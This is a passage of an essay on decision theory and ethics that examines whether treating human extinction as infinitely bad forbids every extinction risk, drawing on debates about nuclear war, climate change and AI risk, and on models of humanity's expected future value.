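# Does the infinite badness of human extinction make every extinction risk impermissible?

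## What does the argument claim, and who has made it?

According to the infinite-loss argument in ethics and decision theory, human extinction would be infinitely bad, so any chance of it carries an infinite expected loss. Nobody may therefore ever take such a chance, however small it is and however much good might come of taking it. Writers on nuclear weapons published versions of the argument in the 1980s. It has since come up in discussions of climate change, particle physics and artificial intelligence, where people more often accuse opponents of making it than defend it themselves.

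### Expected value and infinite loss

The argument uses expected value. To find the expected value of a choice, one multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose a farmer can plant a new crop that will earn 100 in nine years out of ten and lose 400 in the tenth. The expected value is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 400 = 50, so planting is better than leaving the field empty if money is all that matters. If the bad year costs 4,000 instead, the expected value is −310 and the field should stay empty. But if the farmer could reduce the chance of a bad year to one in a million, the loss of 4,000 would take only 0.004 off the expected value, and the crop would be worth almost its full 100.

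No such rescue is possible when the loss is infinite. Infinite disvalue means badness greater than any finite amount. Mathematicians write it −∞ and calculate with it by two rules: any positive probability times −∞ is −∞, and adding any finite number to −∞ leaves −∞. Take an act that brings a finite benefit b with probability 1 − p and extinction with probability p. Its expected value is

(1 − p) × b + p × (−∞) = −∞

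for every p above zero. The size of the benefit drops out, and so does the size of the risk. One chance in two and one chance in a trillion give the same answer. Only p = 0 escapes, because by the usual convention in probability theory an outcome with no chance of happening adds nothing to the sum.

Risk analysts normally exclude infinite losses when they calculate expected loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a survey of the ways AI might destroy civilization, uses the familiar formula, the probability of an event times the average loss if it happens, but explicitly requires the expected loss to be finite. The infinite-loss argument begins by dropping that requirement.

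### The premises

Set out in full, the argument has four premises.

1. Human extinction has value −∞.
2. The act in question has a positive probability of causing human extinction.
3. The value of an act with uncertain outcomes is its expected value, which one finds by multiplying and adding as above.
4. An act with an infinite expected loss is impermissible.

The first three premises imply that the act has an expected value of −∞, provided that none of its other possible outcomes is infinitely good (if one were, the expected value would be undefined). Together with the fourth, they imply that nobody may perform the act.

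Premise 2 is easy to satisfy, because it requires only that extinction not be impossible. In *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (2020), the philosopher Derek Leben gives the example of the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator that physicists at CERN were about to switch on in 2008. A German chemist, Otto Rössler, went to court, arguing that the machine might create a small black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but Leben observes that none of them declared it utterly impossible.

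Premise 4 is a moral premise and needs its own defence, because the other three establish only how bad an act is, not what anyone ought to do about it. The usual rule in decision theory is to choose the available option with the highest expected value. That rule forbids an act with an expected value of −∞ whenever some alternative has a finite expected value, but permits it if every alternative is equally bad. Premise 4 forbids the act whatever the alternatives, so it is more like an absolute moral prohibition, such as a ban on torture, than a rule for making good choices. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng calls an attitude this severe "extremely cautious".

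One can accept all the arithmetic and still reject the conclusion, roughly as Paul Nelson of Texas A&M University does in *Nuclear Disarmament* (2009). Nelson compares a world that keeps its nuclear weapons with one that gives them up. He considers extinction the kind of threat that most clearly deserves an infinite value, and he notes that any nonzero rate of occurrence then makes the expected risk infinite, even after discounting for time. He concludes that expected risk cannot help us choose between the two policies, not that both are wrong, and he looks for another criterion.

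Nelson also notes that the philosopher Neil Manson had earlier discussed this reasoning and named it the "catastrophe argument". Manson regarded it as an extreme case of the precautionary principle and thought it closely resembled Pascal's Wager, the seventeenth-century argument that a chance of infinite reward makes belief in God the only rational bet. Unlike the argument from ruin, which depends on people taking a small risk again and again, the infinite-loss argument's four premises apply even to a single act.

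### Schell's fraction of infinity

The best-known statement of the argument comes from the American journalist Jonathan Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, a book on nuclear war that first ran in *The New Yorker*. After surveying what thousands of megatons of nuclear explosives might do to the ozone layer, the climate, crops, animals and people, Schell concludes that a full-scale war could lead to human extinction, but he acknowledges that it might not. The war may never happen. If it does, the two sides may hold back some of their weapons. If they fire everything, the global effects may be moderate, and if the effects are extreme, the living world may be resilient enough to survive them. He grants that these are substantial reasons to think extinction unlikely.

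Schell then denies that the unlikelihood of extinction should settle the matter. Every earlier risk, he says, lay within the frame of life, and extinction would shatter the frame. In his "mathematical analogy", the risk may be fractional, but the stake "is, humanly speaking, infinite", and "a fraction of infinity is still infinity". He concludes that people have no right to gamble, because if they lost, nobody would get another chance. Scientifically, he accepts, the mere possibility that a nuclear war would end the species is very different from the certainty of it. But morally, he writes, "they are the same", and humanity must deal with nuclear weapons as though it knew that their use would end the species.

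In the next chapter of *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell clarifies what is at stake by asking readers to picture two disasters. In the first, a nuclear war kills most people on Earth, but a few million survive, and their descendants may one day restore the population. In the second, a substance sterilizes everyone but does no other harm, so no one's life is shortened but the species dies out. The second disaster cancels all future generations, a loss Schell considers in a sense even larger than the death of everyone now alive. He calls this loss limitless and eternal, but he doesn't argue in either passage that it is infinite in the mathematical sense.

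If he meant the mathematics literally, his few lines contain most of the infinite-loss argument. The stake is −∞ and the risk is a positive fraction, so their product is −∞, and "we have no right to gamble" serves as premise 4. This reading has the large advantage of explaining his oddest claim. If extinction is infinitely bad, a one per cent chance of it has the same expected loss as certain extinction, which would not be true if the loss were finite, however large.

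On the other hand, Schell may not mean infinity as a quantity. He calls it an analogy, and "humanly speaking" would be an odd way to qualify a number. Infinity may be his image for a loss unlike all others, one that is final and that destroys the setting in which people weigh gains against losses. This reading better fits what he says next, where he restates the point "in other words" and talks about irreversibility without multiplying anything. Irreversibility alone might well justify a ban on gambling with extinction, much as a trustee may not stake a family's entire fortune on a single bet even at excellent odds. But it does not make possibility and certainty morally the same, because anyone who dreads a final loss has every reason to prefer a one-in-a-thousand chance of it to a one-in-two chance.

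The analogy is probably the fairer reading. One small sign is that Schell tells his readers to treat it as settled that a nuclear war would kill everyone, but not that such a war will happen. If he had been calculating with an infinite stake, neither uncertainty would have mattered. An early critic, Brian Martin (1983), in *The fate of extinction arguments*, also took the claim to be about importance. Martin, who worked in a university mathematics department, summarises Schell's position as being that extinction has immeasurably greater significance than even the largest massacre short of it, and does not mention infinite expected loss. If Schell meant only this, he still needs a reason for treating a possible extinction as a certain one.

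### Goodin's case for disarmament

Three years after Schell's book, the political philosopher Robert Goodin published an essay on nuclear disarmament in the journal *Ethics*, which he reprinted in *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy* in 1995. Goodin states the argument from infinity more exactly than Schell did, and he also shows that his own case does not depend on it.

Goodin argues against nuclear deterrence, which even its supporters defend only as a way of making war unlikely. He wants to replace talk of probabilities with three categories, the impossible, the possible and the certain. He thinks that moving a terrible outcome from one category to another, especially from possible to impossible, matters morally in a way that merely changing its odds does not. He gives two separate reasons for thinking about nuclear war this way.

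Goodin writes that where there is any risk of something infinitely awful, probabilities "simply do not matter", because an infinite harm remains infinite when multiplied by any probability above zero. He calls this point true, important and "pretty standard". In a note, he suggests that something could most plausibly be infinitely bad by cutting off an otherwise endless stream of future benefits. He admits that few outcomes are literally infinite, but proposes that the same sort of argument might still work for "virtually infinite" ones, in which he includes all-out nuclear war.

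That extension is weak. A huge finite loss multiplied by a small enough probability is a small expected loss. For example, one chance in a quadrillion of losing a quadrillion is an expected loss of one. We can therefore ignore the probability only if we know it is not that small, which requires the estimate Goodin hoped to avoid. The word "infinite" is used just as loosely in the economics of climate change. In *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, Matthew Rendall (2017) discusses Martin Weitzman's warning of a small chance of ten or even twenty degrees of warming. He remarks that such an outcome could have "essentially infinite disutility", meaning that people might give up anything to avoid it. But people who would give up anything to avoid a certain disaster may not do so to avoid one chance in a quadrillion of the same disaster.

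Goodin's other ground, which he presents as the novel one, does not rely on infinity. It applies under three conditions: the choice might make a morally significant difference to the outcome, judgments about how probable the outcomes are must be highly unreliable, and judgments about which outcomes are possible at all must be highly reliable. He thought nuclear war met these conditions, and complained that deterrence amounted to "playing the odds without knowing the odds". Thirty-five years of peace between the superpowers was too short a period to show how often war would break out. Theories of how wars begin gave conflicting predictions, and none had been shown to be the best. Psychologists had found that people are poor at estimating probabilities and overconfident in their estimates. Strategists could not even agree on whether cruise missiles or space-based defences made all-out war more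 or less likely.

He concluded that unilateral nuclear disarmament, unlike deterrence, would rule out full-scale nuclear war. If one of the two superpowers gave up its nuclear weapons and kept only conventional forces suited to defence, he could find no credible scenario in which the other would launch an all-out nuclear attack on it, because a conqueror does not set out to destroy what it wants to take.

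So Goodin's case does not need infinity. He says that either ground alone would be enough. He also accepts that a country may have to weigh avoiding nuclear war against other aims, such as escaping the rule of tyrants, and he requires only that avoiding the war be at least as important as all the rival considerations combined. This weighing would make little sense if the war were infinitely bad. The argument does not depend on extinction either. It is about all-out nuclear war, and Goodin leaves open whether such a war is so terrible because of the deaths, the ruined cities and civilizations, or the violation of rights.

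Goodin's argument applies only when a catastrophe is possible, its odds are unknown, and some policy would rule it out. At a conference in Aspen, the philosopher Douglas Lackey objected that by Goodin's logic people ought to clear their homes of every potentially lethal object to make murder impossible. Goodin replied that they could keep their kitchen knives, because long experience provides reasonable estimates of how often such things are used as murder weapons. No such experience exists for nuclear weapons. Goodin also accepts that his argument is weaker when the policy would not rule out the catastrophe. If the remaining nuclear power were mad or bent on genocide, disarming would no longer rule out an attack, and he allows that the moral case for unilateral disarmament would then lose much of its force. He makes a similar allowance for a world with more than two great nuclear arsenals,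 where all but one would have to be eliminated to rule out nuclear war.

Others at the time argued for disarmament with ordinary finite comparisons. Lackey, in *Immoral Risks*, estimated that a two-sided nuclear war under deterrence would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack on a country that had disarmed. A utilitarian could then prefer deterrence only if war under deterrence were more than fifteen times less likely than an attack after disarmament, and Lackey did not believe it was. Jeff McMahan (1986) relied on a similar principle. He held that, other things equal, a policy is better if it makes a very bad outcome less likely, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely, as long as the increase in probability is not significantly greater than the decrease. Both arguments depend on rough probabilities, and either can fail if those probabilities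 are different. If one side of the comparison had been an infinite loss, Lackey's factor of fifteen would have been irrelevant.

### The argument in the debate about AI

Few people assert the infinite-loss argument about AI. Leben states it most clearly, but he attributes it to others. He calls those who think general AI is too dangerous to create "Anti-Natalists", and he connects the position with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the author Sam Harris and Elon Musk. He reconstructs their reasoning in three premises: if an event has a plausible likelihood of infinite losses, its risk outweighs any finite expected benefits; the destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss; and there is a plausible likelihood that AI will destroy humanity. He quotes none of the four as saying that the loss is infinite. Leben supplies that claim himself, and at one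 point he describes the loss as "perhaps infinite".

Leben's version differs from the four premises above in two ways. It concludes that the risk of creating AI outweighs the benefits, but not that creating AI is impermissible. It also refers to a "plausible" likelihood, whereas the bare argument needs only a positive one. Leben adds this threshold so that worries like Rössler's black hole need not count. The addition is sensible, but the arithmetic doesn't support it, because any positive probability, however small, multiplied by −∞ is still −∞.

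Leben, who has put the argument about AI most explicitly, calls each premise extremely credible but does not accept the conclusion, and he favours building AI. He reasons that humanity might also die out because it has no superintelligent AI to protect it from other threats. He holds that the two infinite losses then cancel, so the choice depends on the finite benefits.

Infinite value also appears briefly in the economics of AI. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) point out that if future welfare counts as much as present welfare, a future in which humans never go extinct has infinite value, while one that ends in extinction at any date has only finite value. They compare the two outcomes but don't claim that a small probability of the worse one is intolerable. In the rest of their analysis, they treat extinction as a finite loss by discounting the future and letting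 welfare fall to zero at extinction, and they ask how much risk a benevolent planner would accept in return for faster growth.

Critics of the concern about AI attribute Pascalian reasoning to its supporters far more readily than the supporters endorse it themselves. *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), a sceptical essay, compares the belief that AI threatens humanity with Pascal's Wager and argues that both pay too much attention to how bad the outcome would be and too little to how likely it is. The journalist Dylan Matthews raised a related objection to funding the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. He used the example of Pascal's Mugging, a puzzle in which someone makes a barely credible promise of an astronomical reward. According to *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*, the institute had rejected such reasoning years before. Yudkowsky had devised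 the puzzle himself and presented it as an unsolved problem, not as advice. The reward in the puzzle is also usually finite, so even an advocate who accepted the mugger's offer would not have to believe that extinction is an infinite loss.

Some defenders of the concern explicitly reject wager reasoning. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* argues that people think very badly about chances like one in a sextillion, and that anyone who takes such chances seriously must also consider countless other far-fetched possibilities, some of which favor the opposite action. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* adds that a risk of one in ten or one in a hundred is far larger than such chances, and that a risk of one in a thousand does not fall into the same category merely because it is smaller.

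Most of the figures cited in the debate are of this ordinary size. Growiec and Prettner report that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability of doom from AI at about 50%, and that the heads of several AI companies put it at roughly 10 to 25%. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average probability of 5% for human extinction or near-extinction from all causes by 2100, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points. Yann LeCun, another leading computer scientist, puts the risk from AI at practically zero. Someone who accepts any of these estimates except LeCun's can argue for great caution on the basis of a large finite loss, without assuming that the loss is infinite.

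Opponents who accept these terms dispute the probabilities. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make the risk a top priority for society, but denies that anyone has good grounds for such a figure. Goodin had made much the same complaint about nuclear war, but concluded that when the odds are unknowable, we should act to remove the possibility. Neither side assumes that extinction is infinitely bad. If it were, it would hardly matter whether the true probability was 10% or one in a billion.

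## Why would the loss of humanity count as infinite?

People who use the premise that extinction has value −∞ rarely defend it. Goodin came closest when he remarked on an endless stream of benefits being cut short. The most natural ground for the premise is the loss of an endless future of good lives, whose value is added up. One might also argue, without adding up any value, that no human purpose could outweigh extinction because it would end all human valuing, or that humanity has a worth that nobody may exchange for anything else.

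### An endless future of good lives

A society can continue indefinitely by replacing members who die. If it continues forever and every year of human life contains some positive amount of welfare, the total welfare is infinite, and extinction at any date would lose an infinite amount of future welfare.

Ng (1991), in *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious*, examined this reasoning for policies such as nuclear power and genetic engineering, which may bring a certain gain but also lower humanity's chance of survival. Someone who is "extremely cautious" refuses any such policy, however large the finite gain. A "very cautious" person gives survival enormous weight but will accept a small enough risk for a large enough gain. Ng held that the choice between these attitudes depends on whether our expected welfare is infinite. To isolate that question, he assumed that humanity acts as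 a single body trying to maximise its expected welfare over all time, and he left out animals.

Ng first rejected the simple version of the argument because we cannot be certain of living for ever. The sun will run out of heat, the universe may run down, and a fatal collision with some object in space could come well before either. But uncertainty alone does not make expected welfare finite. Someone who gives immortality a chance of one in a thousand still expects infinite welfare, because a thousandth of infinity is infinite. Ng also needs the chance of surviving to a given date to shrink towards zero fast enough as the date gets later, as it does in his model.

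Let P be the probability that humanity survives until time t, and W its welfare at that time. Expected welfare is the integral of one times the other:

EW = ∫ P(t) W(t) dt, from now to infinity.

Humanity's expected future welfare is the welfare at each moment, multiplied by the probability that anyone will be alive then, and summed over time. Ng considered several ways the risk of extinction might change. It might be concentrated in the next thousand years, or it might stay fairly low until the sun fails. He found no strong reason to believe either, and assumed a constant rate of risk, r. At 0.1% a year, humanity's life expectancy is 1/r, or 1,000 years, and it has an even chance of lasting about 693 years.

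If welfare meanwhile grows at a constant rate i, then

EW = ∫ P₀W₀ e^((i − r)t) dt = P₀W₀/(r − i) when r is greater than i,

where P₀ and W₀ are the values at the start. When r is not greater than i, the integral is infinite. So the result depends on a race between growth and risk. With a risk of 0.1% a year and no growth, the future is worth 1,000 years of present welfare. Growth of 0.09% a year raises that to 10,000 years, and growth of 0.1% makes it infinite.

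Ng answered the question of whether expected welfare is infinite with "an emphatic 'no!'", because growth cannot exceed the yearly risk of extinction for ever. At the time, it seemed to do so comfortably. World population was growing by more than 1% a year, and incomes were rising too. Ng thought the yearly risk was far below 1%, perhaps about 0.01%, since a 1% risk would give us less than a 37% chance of lasting another century.

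Population will hit a limit first. At 1% growth a year, the number of people would multiply by about 2.7 × 10⁸⁶ in 20,000 years. Their bodies alone would need more matter than exists within 20,000 light-years, the farthest anyone could travel in that time. The shortage would then get worse. Doubling the time to 40,000 years doubles the distance people can reach, which gives them eight times as much matter if matter is spread fairly evenly, but it multiplies the population by another 2.7 × 10⁸⁶. Even a much lower growth rate, such as 0.001% a year, only postpones the problem.

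Ng argued that welfare per person could not rise forever either, because a human brain can enjoy only so much, however good its circumstances. He allowed that people might one day transform themselves, perhaps by genetic engineering, to be capable of a million or even a trillion times as much happiness. But once they had made their brains as efficient as possible, any further increase would require bigger brains, and the supply of matter limits brain size just as it limits population.

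He is right mathematically. If welfare can grow no faster than the cube of time, while the chance of survival falls exponentially, the integral is finite for every constant r above zero. He concluded that we should be very cautious but need not be extremely cautious. He also described an odd intermediate case, in which expected welfare is infinite only for a transformed humanity. We would then have to be extremely cautious about everything except the transformation itself, about which we would only have to be very cautious.

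A finite total can still be very large. Ng (2016) later argued that we should discount future welfare only because it might not come about, at a rate of 0.01% a year or less. At 0.01%, and with no growth in welfare, the future is worth 10,000 years of present welfare.

Sandberg and Manheim (2021), in *What is the upper limit of value?*, extended Ng's argument with figures for the Milky Way. Economic growth of 2% a year for 100,000 years would multiply world output by 10⁸⁶⁰. Yet even if people converted the galaxy's entire mass into human beings at once, and each of them produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars of value a year, growth over those 100,000 years would average only about 0.3% a year. They also noted that, on the standard account of an expanding universe, the amount of matter we can ever reach is finite, which is a tighter limit than Ng's.

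### Caring only partly about the future

Ng also found that an infinite future creates a paradox for people who care about their successors, but less than they care about themselves. He thought this described almost everyone.

Suppose the present generation will give up one unit of its own welfare only if future people gain at least N units, where N is finite but greater than one. If N is 100, the present generation counts a loss to future people at a hundredth of its size. If expected future welfare is infinite, a policy with a small chance of destroying the future has an infinite expected loss, and a hundredth of that loss is still infinite. This partly selfish generation must therefore refuse the policy, just as an impartial one would.

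The present generation might instead accept a 0.1% chance of destroying the future in return for x units of its own welfare. Ng showed that this conflicts with how it makes its other trades. Suppose it raises x, demanding more before it takes the risk, and also raises N, giving up less in ordinary exchanges. Raising x leaves the present somewhat worse off but reduces the risk of destruction, and that reduction is worth an infinite amount to the future. Raising N benefits the present and takes only a finite amount from the future. If N rises enough, both the present and the future are better off. The generation can repeat this from any finite values of x and N, so it never reaches a pair of values it has good reason to keep.

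Someone might answer that N should be infinite, and that no ordinary sacrifice for the future could then matter, because infinity minus any finite amount is still infinity. Ng replied that each generation's welfare is finite, and the total is infinite only because the generations never end. If we could greatly improve the lives of the next three generations with little sacrifice, we plainly should. This reply is persuasive, but it compares policies by the difference they make, whereas Schell's claim that possible and certain extinction are morally the same works only if we compare totals, which are infinite either way.

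Ng rejected one further way to avoid the problem, in which the present generation maximises its own welfare and considers the future only to break ties. He thought it irrational to give one good absolute priority over another. A starving man may refuse to sell a bowl of rice for any number of trinkets, but if he likes trinkets at all, he will surely trade a tiny fraction of one grain for them.

The paradox shows that believing in an infinite future would be awkward for people with ordinary, limited concern for others, but it is not evidence that the future is finite. Ng relies on his argument about matter and brains to support that claim.

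### Lasting risk makes the stake finite

If the value of each century doesn't grow, there is no need to consider matter or brains at all. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, used a simple model that he credited to Toby Ord and Thomas Adamczewski. Every century of human existence has the same value v. Each century also brings the same probability r of extinction, after which nothing of value happens. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

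v × [(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + …] = v(1 − r)/r.

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth four centuries like the present one. At 0.1%, it is worth 999.

The result that mainly interested Thorstad is that, in this model, an action that cuts this century's risk by some fraction, and leaves later risks unchanged, is worth that fraction of v. Removing this century's risk altogether would be worth v, the value of one century, whether the risk had been 20% or 2%, because those who survive this century face the same danger in the next.

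*High risk, low reward*, a later version of the paper, allows the value of a century to grow. Its formulas give the following values for the whole future, as multiples of the present century's value.

| How the value of a century grows | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 4 | 999 |
| In proportion to time | 20 | 999,000 |
| With the square of time | 180 | about 2 billion |
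| With the cube of time | 2,420 | about 6 trillion |
| Exponentially | infinite if growth is 25% a century or more | infinite if growth is slightly above 0.1% a century or more |

If settlers spread through space in every direction at a steady speed, one might expect growth with the cube of time. The future is infinitely valuable only if growth is exponential and keeps pace with the risk, as Ng had found. *High risk, low reward* calls endless exponential growth implausible. If income per person kept growing at 2.1% a year, it would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries. Someone a million times richer than another person is also probably not a million times better off.

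This result matters for the infinite-loss argument because of background risk, the extinction risk that remains whichever available option people choose. Suppose that background risk never falls below some fixed level, even one as low as one in a million per century. The future is then worth at most 999,999 centuries if each century has the same value, and more, but still a finite amount, if the value of a century grows with the cube of time. So anyone who bases an infinite loss on an endless future must assume that background risk will eventually fall towards zero, which is an optimistic assumption for people who think humanity is in grave danger.

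Schell made nearly the opposite assumption. He imagined a clock showing how long people could be sure they had left before a nuclear holocaust. Disarmament and lasting political arrangements might add decades or centuries to it, but no generation could ever do away with the clock, because people would always have the means of destroying themselves within reach. Moving into space would not help, since people would take the knowledge of how to build the weapons with them. The danger could still become steadily more remote without ever disappearing. But if Schell thought its probability would stay above some minimum, he could not also claim that the expected value of the future is infinite because it is endless.

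All these calculations treat r as known. Someone who is unsure how low it might fall has a harder sum to do.

### What if the physics is wrong?

Handfield points out in *A good exit* that the alternative to extinction now is extinction later, not eternal existence, because the stars will go out and the universe will become too cold for life. The loss is therefore the difference between a shorter and a longer history. He knew of no rival theory about the fate of the universe that would let our species exist for ever.

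The physics might still be mistaken. Sandberg and Manheim admit that they cannot refute this objection, but they give two reasons to doubt that better physics would restore infinite value. New theories usually build on old ones instead of discarding them, and recent physics has tended to find stricter limits. Relativity, for example, allows fewer kinds of motion than Newton's mechanics did. Sandberg and Manheim still think it reasonable to assign a very small probability to laws of nature that permit infinities.

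Even a small chance of infinite value may be enough to make the expected value infinite. In an online discussion of *The upper limit of value*, one commenter puts the chance that physics is wrong about finitude at more than 0.1%, and concludes that expected value is infinite. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* similarly argues that if there is any chance our descendants will find a way to create infinitely many happy minds, the expected number of happy minds is infinite. *On infinite ethics* also takes seriously the possibility of affecting infinitely many people, but concedes that doing so by ordinary cause and effect would require stranger science.

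The reply's arithmetic is sound, and it would be rash to put the probability at exactly zero. But even with new physics, extinction would be an infinite loss only if our own descendants had endless resources and a risk of dying out that kept shrinking. An infinite universe would not be enough if most of it lay out of reach, because extinction here would take nothing away from people we could never have affected. Sandberg and Manheim make a similar point about "Boltzmann brains", conscious minds that might form by chance, in endless numbers, long after the stars have died. Even if their experiences matter morally, we can do almost nothing to affect them, except perhaps by destroying space itself.

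The reply also changes the argument's first premise. Extinction now has value −∞ only if some unlikely physical hypothesis is true, and the rest of the argument depends on multiplying a small probability by infinity. A commenter on *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argued that if such a possibility gives one decision infinite expected value, it does the same for the alternatives, since the possibility exists whichever option we choose. *High risk, low reward* adds that the decision theory of infinite values is unsettled, and advises against drawing practical conclusions from any particular version of it. That advice seems right, at least until someone can say which of our present choices would make an infinite future more likely.

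### The end of all valuing

One may think extinction is infinitely bad even if the future is short. Schell called it "an abyss in which all human purposes would be drowned for all time", and contrasted it with the defeat of any particular purpose. One could argue from this that nothing people value could outweigh extinction. People take risks for the sake of something, such as liberty, knowledge or wealth, and extinction would destroy that along with everything else they cared about.

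This does show that no human purpose is worth certain extinction, because none would survive it, but it doesn't show that no purpose is worth a small risk of extinction. An individual's death also ends all of that person's plans and pleasures, yet people reasonably cross busy roads to visit their friends. They risk losing everything they have, but that is a finite amount, and a small enough chance of losing it can be worth taking.

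The same is true of humanity. Let V be the total worth of everything people will ever value, and suppose that an act would add b to it but carries a probability p of losing it all. The act's expected value is (1 − p) × (V + b), which is more than V whenever p is small enough. The loss is infinite only if V is infinite, and that again depends on the assumption of an endless future.

The end of valuing might even imply a value of zero instead of −∞. If nothing is good or bad without someone to value it, a world without valuers contains nothing good or bad. Its value would be zero, or perhaps undefined. Growiec and Prettner chose zero, letting welfare fall to that level at extinction. A value of −∞ would require something infinitely terrible in the empty world, but nobody would be left for whom anything could be terrible.

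In a subtler version, extinction also damages the lives that come before it. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that many ordinary activities have value for us partly because we expect other people to continue them. James Lenman compared the dismay we would feel at imminent extinction to that of a couple who planned to have children and discover that they cannot. Handfield considers this harm to the last generations the most powerful reason for prolonging the species. But some generation will suffer it whenever humanity ends, and it affects a finite number of people. Scheffler has at times suggested that our projects need infinitely many descendants to carry them on. If that were so, and humanity is going to die out eventually anyway, our projects would already have lost their value, and extinction next year could hardly remove it. Handfield assumes, more plausibly, that a project needs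 successors only for a substantial but limited time.

### A worth that admits no exchange

Many people would say that humanity's value can't be weighed against other goods. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses a similar view, which he calls conservatism. He takes it from G. A. Cohen, who held that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even when we could replace it with something more valuable. Johann Frick applied the idea to our species, arguing that humanity is valuable in itself because of its unique intellectual, emotional and ethical capacities, and that the proper response is to care that it continues. This would explain why most people want humanity to last but feel no need to make its population as large as possible.

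Conservatism helps a defender of the infinite-loss argument because it does not depend on how long humanity could last or how many people might live. But as Mogensen points out, it concerns the right response to particular things, whereas a calculation needs a theory that assigns values to whole outcomes. How to get from one to the other is an open question. One could rank possible histories so that the survival of valuable things counts heavily in their favour, but that weight need not be infinite. Cohen described only a bias towards keeping what we have.

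On a stricter view, nobody may exchange humanity for any other good. That still leaves open what we should do about risks. Parents who would not sell their child for any sum will drive the child to a birthday party, knowing that there might be a crash. They do not treat a one-in-a-million chance of the child's death as equivalent to the death. If losing humanity had value −∞, we would have to treat every chance of losing it as infinitely bad, but refusing to exchange humanity for other goods does not commit anyone to that.

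Sandberg and Manheim consider people who find one good "infinitely better" than another, such as someone who would not give up their life for any number of bananas. If the world can hold only so many bananas, say a billion, we can represent this preference with ordinary numbers by valuing the life at a billion and one bananas. No possible pile of bananas then outweighs the life, but a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it counts for less than a single banana, so the person may sensibly take that risk for a banana. A finite value can therefore represent a refusal to make any certain exchange, but not a refusal to take any risk. The infinite-loss argument was supposed to establish that every risk must be refused, so anyone who assigns −∞ because of the first refusal has assumed the argument's conclusion.

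The claim that humanity's value cannot be compared with that of other goods does not show that losing humanity would be infinitely bad. If two things are not comparable, neither is better than the other, so neither is infinitely better.

### Doubts about whether extinction is bad

Some people think extinction would be bad only because of the suffering and early deaths it would involve. They would judge Schell's imaginary sterilizing substance very differently from the way he did. Since the substance shortens no one's life, they would say it harms only living people who wanted children or wanted their work to continue. They would see nothing to regret in the end of the species if everyone freely decided to have no children. On this view, the greatest possible loss is the loss suffered by the people alive at the time, which is appalling but finite.

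On a related view, called the procreation asymmetry, adding a miserable life makes the world worse, but adding a happy life does not make it better. If that is true, an endless series of happy lives adds nothing to the case for survival, which removes the most natural reason to count extinction as an infinite loss. Some have even inferred that extinction would be an improvement, since the future will surely include some miserable lives, and the happy ones cannot make up for them.

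Mogensen shows that this last step is faulty by comparing three outcomes. In the first, only Ann exists, at a welfare level of 5. In the second, Ann is still at 5 and Ben also exists, at 1. In the third, both are at 4. The third outcome is better than the second because it is more equal and has more total welfare. The second is not worse than the first because it only adds a life worth living. So the third cannot be worse than the first, even though Ann has lost a unit of welfare and the only other change, Ben's existence, was supposed to be neutral. Adding good lives can therefore cancel out something bad. Mogensen adds that it can also cancel out something good, which makes it hard for someone who accepts the asymmetry to show that survival is better than extinction for some other reason.

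Others think extinction would be positively good. The philosopher David Benatar holds that coming into existence is always a harm and that it would be better if there were no more people. Negative utilitarians, who want only to minimise suffering, seem committed to a similar view, though Mogensen notes that their argument supports the end of all creatures that can suffer, not specifically of humans. Few philosophers now take negative utilitarianism seriously. More of them worry about what people do to animals, and Mogensen cites the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor, who thought the rest of the living world would probably greet our disappearance with "a hearty 'Good riddance!'".

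Even someone who disagrees with all of them can see the problem they create for an infinite stake. In the integral, Ng assumes that welfare, W, is positive. If the future will contain more misery than happiness, W is negative, and the same growth makes survival infinitely bad instead of infinitely good. Derek Parfit, who cared a great deal about avoiding extinction, wrote only that our descendants "might" make the future very good. A person who gives some probability to an endless good future and some to an endless bad one has to add ∞ to −∞, and that sum is undefined.

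## Can the expected loss be infinite if extinction is only finitely bad?

The expected loss from extinction could be infinite even if extinction is only finitely bad. When there is no limit to how large the possible outcomes can get, their expected value may be infinite even though each outcome is finite. Humanity might be certain to die out eventually, so that extinction now would destroy only a finite amount of value, while the expected size of that amount is infinite.

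### The St Petersburg gamble

The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the classic example in 1713, and his cousin Daniel later discussed it in a journal of the St Petersburg academy, which gave the game its name. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If that happens on the first toss, the player wins 2 ducats. If it happens on the second, the prize is 4, on the third 8, and so on, doubling each time. The chances of these prizes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the expected value is

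½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Every prize is finite, the coin will almost certainly land heads before long, and three players in four will win only 2 or 4 ducats. The expected value is still infinite because the prizes grow as fast as their chances shrink. If each prize were only one and a half times the last, starting at 1.5 ducats, the expected value would be 3 ducats.

Suppose the player must pay these sums instead of winning them. The expected loss is infinite, and so is the expected loss from a one-in-a-trillion chance of having to play. A defender of the infinite-loss argument can therefore drop its first premise and claim only that the expected value of humanity's future is infinite, so that any act with a positive chance of ending it has an infinite expected loss.

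The game's expected value is infinite only because of prizes that almost nobody will ever win. If a casino can pay out at most about a billion ducats, it can cover only thirty doublings, and the game's expected value is 31 ducats. If the casino can pay out a trillion, the expected value rises to 41.

### When nobody knows the risk

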